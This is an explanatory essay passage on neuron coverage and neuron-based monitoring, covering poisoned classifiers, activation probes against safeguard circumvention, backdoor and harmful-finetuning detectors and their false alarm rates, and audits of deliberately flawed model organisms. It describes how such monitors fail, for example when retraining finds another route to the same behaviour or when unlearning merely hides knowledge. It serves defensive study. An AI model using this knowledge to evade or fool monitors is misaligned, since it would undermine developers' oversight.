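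In a poisoning attack, someone tampers with the training data so that the network learns to make mistakes on certain inputs. One of Usman and colleagues' poisoned digit classifiers had an accuracy of 98.63% on the ordinary test images but only 10.38% on poisoned ones, about what guessing would give. If the network used separate neurons for the poisoned images, coverage might show that the ordinary tests had never activated them, but it would give no warning if the network used the same neurons for both kinds of image.

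Low coverage is therefore more informative than high coverage. When each neuron's range was split into ten sections, the tests of TinyTaxiNet reached only 62% of the sections, and Usman and colleagues suggest that the simulated images may not be varied enough. That is a useful lead, but dead neurons, which don't fire on any input, could also explain the low coverage. About a third of the network's neurons never rose above zero on any test, and some of these may be dead. Running the training data through the network would show which of them can fire.

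Usman and colleagues also suggest pruning neurons that the tests never cover. This seems risky for a network that guides a plane, since an uncovered neuron might matter only on an unusual runway.

Some researchers expect structural measures like these to be used in safety certification because they resemble the measures engineers already use for other software. This resemblance makes them easier to adopt, but it isn't evidence that they find faults in networks.

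Researchers still disagree about how to measure coverage. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026) critically reviews a newer criterion that works layer by layer and accounts for the distribution of activations.

Neuron coverage has a further problem in language models, most of which now use gated neurons, whose activations can be negative. If such a neuron is positive on half of all tokens, the chance that 20 unrelated tokens leave it uncovered at a threshold of 0 is less than one in a million. Almost any paragraph would then cover nearly every neuron. A higher threshold would help, but the basic definition would still ignore strong negative activations, which can affect the output as much as positive ones.

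### Neurons as detectors

Developers usually monitor a language model by reading what it writes, including its written reasoning. Anthropic's interpretability team no longer expects this to be enough, because as models become more capable, more of their reasoning does not appear in the text (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The team therefore wants monitors that read activations directly.

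Shone and Dunlap tested whether individual MLP neurons in open-weight models could detect a given kind of content without extra training. Either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search picked the neurons, using the passages that activated them most, their automatically generated descriptions and the J-lens readings of their output vectors. High activations of these neurons on a new text then suggest that it contains that kind of content.

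Neurons picked from their descriptions generally detected harmful text better than keyword search or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A keyword search for "explosive" misses a request that avoids the word and flags a news report about a quarry, while a neuron can respond to the meaning of the whole passage. A classifier can combine many neurons and is trained to reduce its errors, so it should usually beat a few hand-picked neurons.

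The neurons' main advantage is that developers can use them immediately. When a new kind of misuse appears, nobody has a labelled set of examples yet, but a developer could monitor a suitable neuron while collecting one. Choosing the activation threshold for an alarm still requires labelled examples, because without them the developer can't measure how often a given threshold causes false alarms.

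A monitor that uses several neurons also needs a way to combine their activations. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) used "safety neurons" to detect unsafe outputs before the model generated them. It also found that the key neurons for safety and helpfulness overlapped considerably, but that the two required different activation patterns in the shared neurons. A monitor that only checked whether a shared neuron was active could therefore fail to distinguish a helpful answer from a dangerous one.

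Trained monitors of this general kind are already in use. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both deployed activation probes to detect attempts to get round their models' safeguards. A probe checks everything first, which takes far less computation than having another language model read it all. These probes learn from examples and can use any direction in the activations, so their success doesn't show that single neurons would work as well.

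### Error rates in ordinary use

A monitor runs on every input, whereas an explanation of one answer can be correct even if it applies to no other. Most inputs are harmless, so a monitor's usefulness depends heavily on how often it raises a false alarm.

*Watch the Weights* (2025) reports tests of WeightWatch, a monitor for finetuned models, on 13 models with backdoors (hidden behaviours set off by a particular trigger). The monitor flagged between 44% and 100% of the completions with a trigger, depending on the model, and less than 1.2% of harmless ones.

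Suppose that one completion in 10,000 contains a trigger. Among a million completions, WeightWatch would detect between 44 and 100 of the 100 triggered ones. At a false alarm rate of 1.2%, it would also flag about 12,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms would be real. A monitor like this could work well as a first filter, with a slower and more accurate method checking what it flags, but its alarms alone would be a poor reason to block a user automatically.

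The false alarm rate also depends on which harmless cases researchers test. *CANARY* (2026) describes a method for detecting harmful finetuning from a model's hidden states (its internal activations). A method that reacted to any finetuning would look perfect if researchers compared only harmfully finetuned models with untouched ones. *CANARY* therefore also reports tests with harmless finetuning, on a legal persona and on random tokens. The AUROC was about 0.5 in both cases, no better than guessing, so finetuning alone doesn't trigger the method.

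A test based on the model's outputs was much less sensitive. It began to detect harmful finetuning only when 7.5% of the training data was harmful. At that level, the model gave harmful answers to 4 of the 30 test prompts (13.3%).

The controls don't rule out the possibility that the method responds to medical text in general, because the harmful training data was medical advice while the harmless data was legal or random. Harmless medical advice would be a better control.

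### What the labels teach a detector

A similar problem arises when researchers use labels to choose neurons. Suppose they look for neurons that fire more on harmful requests than on safe ones. They may find neurons for weapons, which fire whether or not the model is about to refuse. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026), a study of models that take both images and text, warns about this and tries to label each example by what the model does. A request can then fall into one of four groups:

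| | Model refuses | Model complies |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | Kept as a positive example | Discarded |
| Safe request | Discarded | Kept as a negative example |

This doesn't fully solve the problem, because every positive example is still harmful and every negative one is still safe. A weapons neuron could separate the two groups as well as a refusal neuron could. The two neurons would differ on the discarded cases, because the weapons neuron should fire on a harmful request that the model accepts and the refusal neuron shouldn't.

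The study uses this step only as a first screening, which leaves 1,800 to 2,300 candidate neurons per model. It then swaps activations to find which candidates affect the model's behaviour. This order is sensible because labels can shorten the list with little compute, and an intervention can then test the remaining neurons.

A weapons neuron is good enough for flagging conversations about weapons, but telling whether the model is about to comply with a request requires a neuron that tracks the model's decision.

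### When the inputs or the network change

An indicator that works on one kind of input can fail on another. Vaddi and Vaddi's hallucination classifiers did little better than guessing on subjects they hadn't been trained on. According to Blicharz and Grunwald, Borile and Abrate (2025) identified "confounding neurons" in a BERT model finetuned to detect AI-generated text. These neurons made the detector worse on unfamiliar kinds of text.

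Knowing what makes a neuron fire can help predict such failures. Suppose a neuron detects AI-generated text because it fires on long dashes. Anyone who knows this can predict that it will miss AI-generated text without long dashes and wrongly flag human text that has them. Someone who knows only that it was 95% accurate on last year's text can't tell when it will stop working, and has to keep testing it on new text.

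Changing the network can also break an indicator. Suppose the exclusive-or network is retrained to output 1 whenever either input is 1, which changes the outgoing weight of h2 from −2 to −1. On the input (1, 1), the output becomes 2 − 1 = 1, but h3 still outputs 0 because its own weights haven't changed. h3 matched the old network's output on every input, and it is now wrong on a quarter of them. A monitor that reads something the network uses can fail too, if retraining gives the network another way to produce the same behaviour.

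A neuron can also be essential to an explanation but make a poor alarm. For example, the exclusive-or network needs h1, but h1's activation is highest when the answer is 0. Changing that activation and seeing how the output changes tests h1's role, regardless of how well h1 predicts the answer on its own.

### Auditing a finetuned model

False alarms matter less in an audit, because the auditor only uses neurons to decide where to look. The auditor can then try to provoke the suspected behaviour and see whether it occurs.

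Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a finetuned model with the same neuron in the base version. They found that finetuning reuses functions the neurons acquired during the original training. What researchers learned about a neuron in the base model can therefore still help an auditor understand its role in the finetuned one.

Shone and Dunlap tried this on "model organisms", models that researchers have deliberately given a known flaw. Some had backdoors. Others showed emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly more widely, or subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated outputs. The neurons helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours. Shone and Dunlap also built auditing methods that find these behaviours from the weights, so the auditor doesn't have to guess a backdoor's trigger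 first.

These tests are encouraging because the right answer is known. But they may be easier than real audits, since a specific flaw that was trained in deliberately can leave a clearer trace than one that emerges gradually from ordinary training.

Shone and Dunlap also examined models that had gone through "unlearning" meant to remove hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. The unlearning that generalised seemed to work rather like a backdoor, with the hazardous topic acting as a trigger. *Watch the Weights* reports similar evidence. On three unlearned models, WeightWatch detected between 36% and 95% of the encounters with supposedly forgotten content, and steering the models sometimes restored the lost abilities. Someone who measured only how many cybersecurity questions such a model got wrong would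 have concluded that the knowledge was gone.
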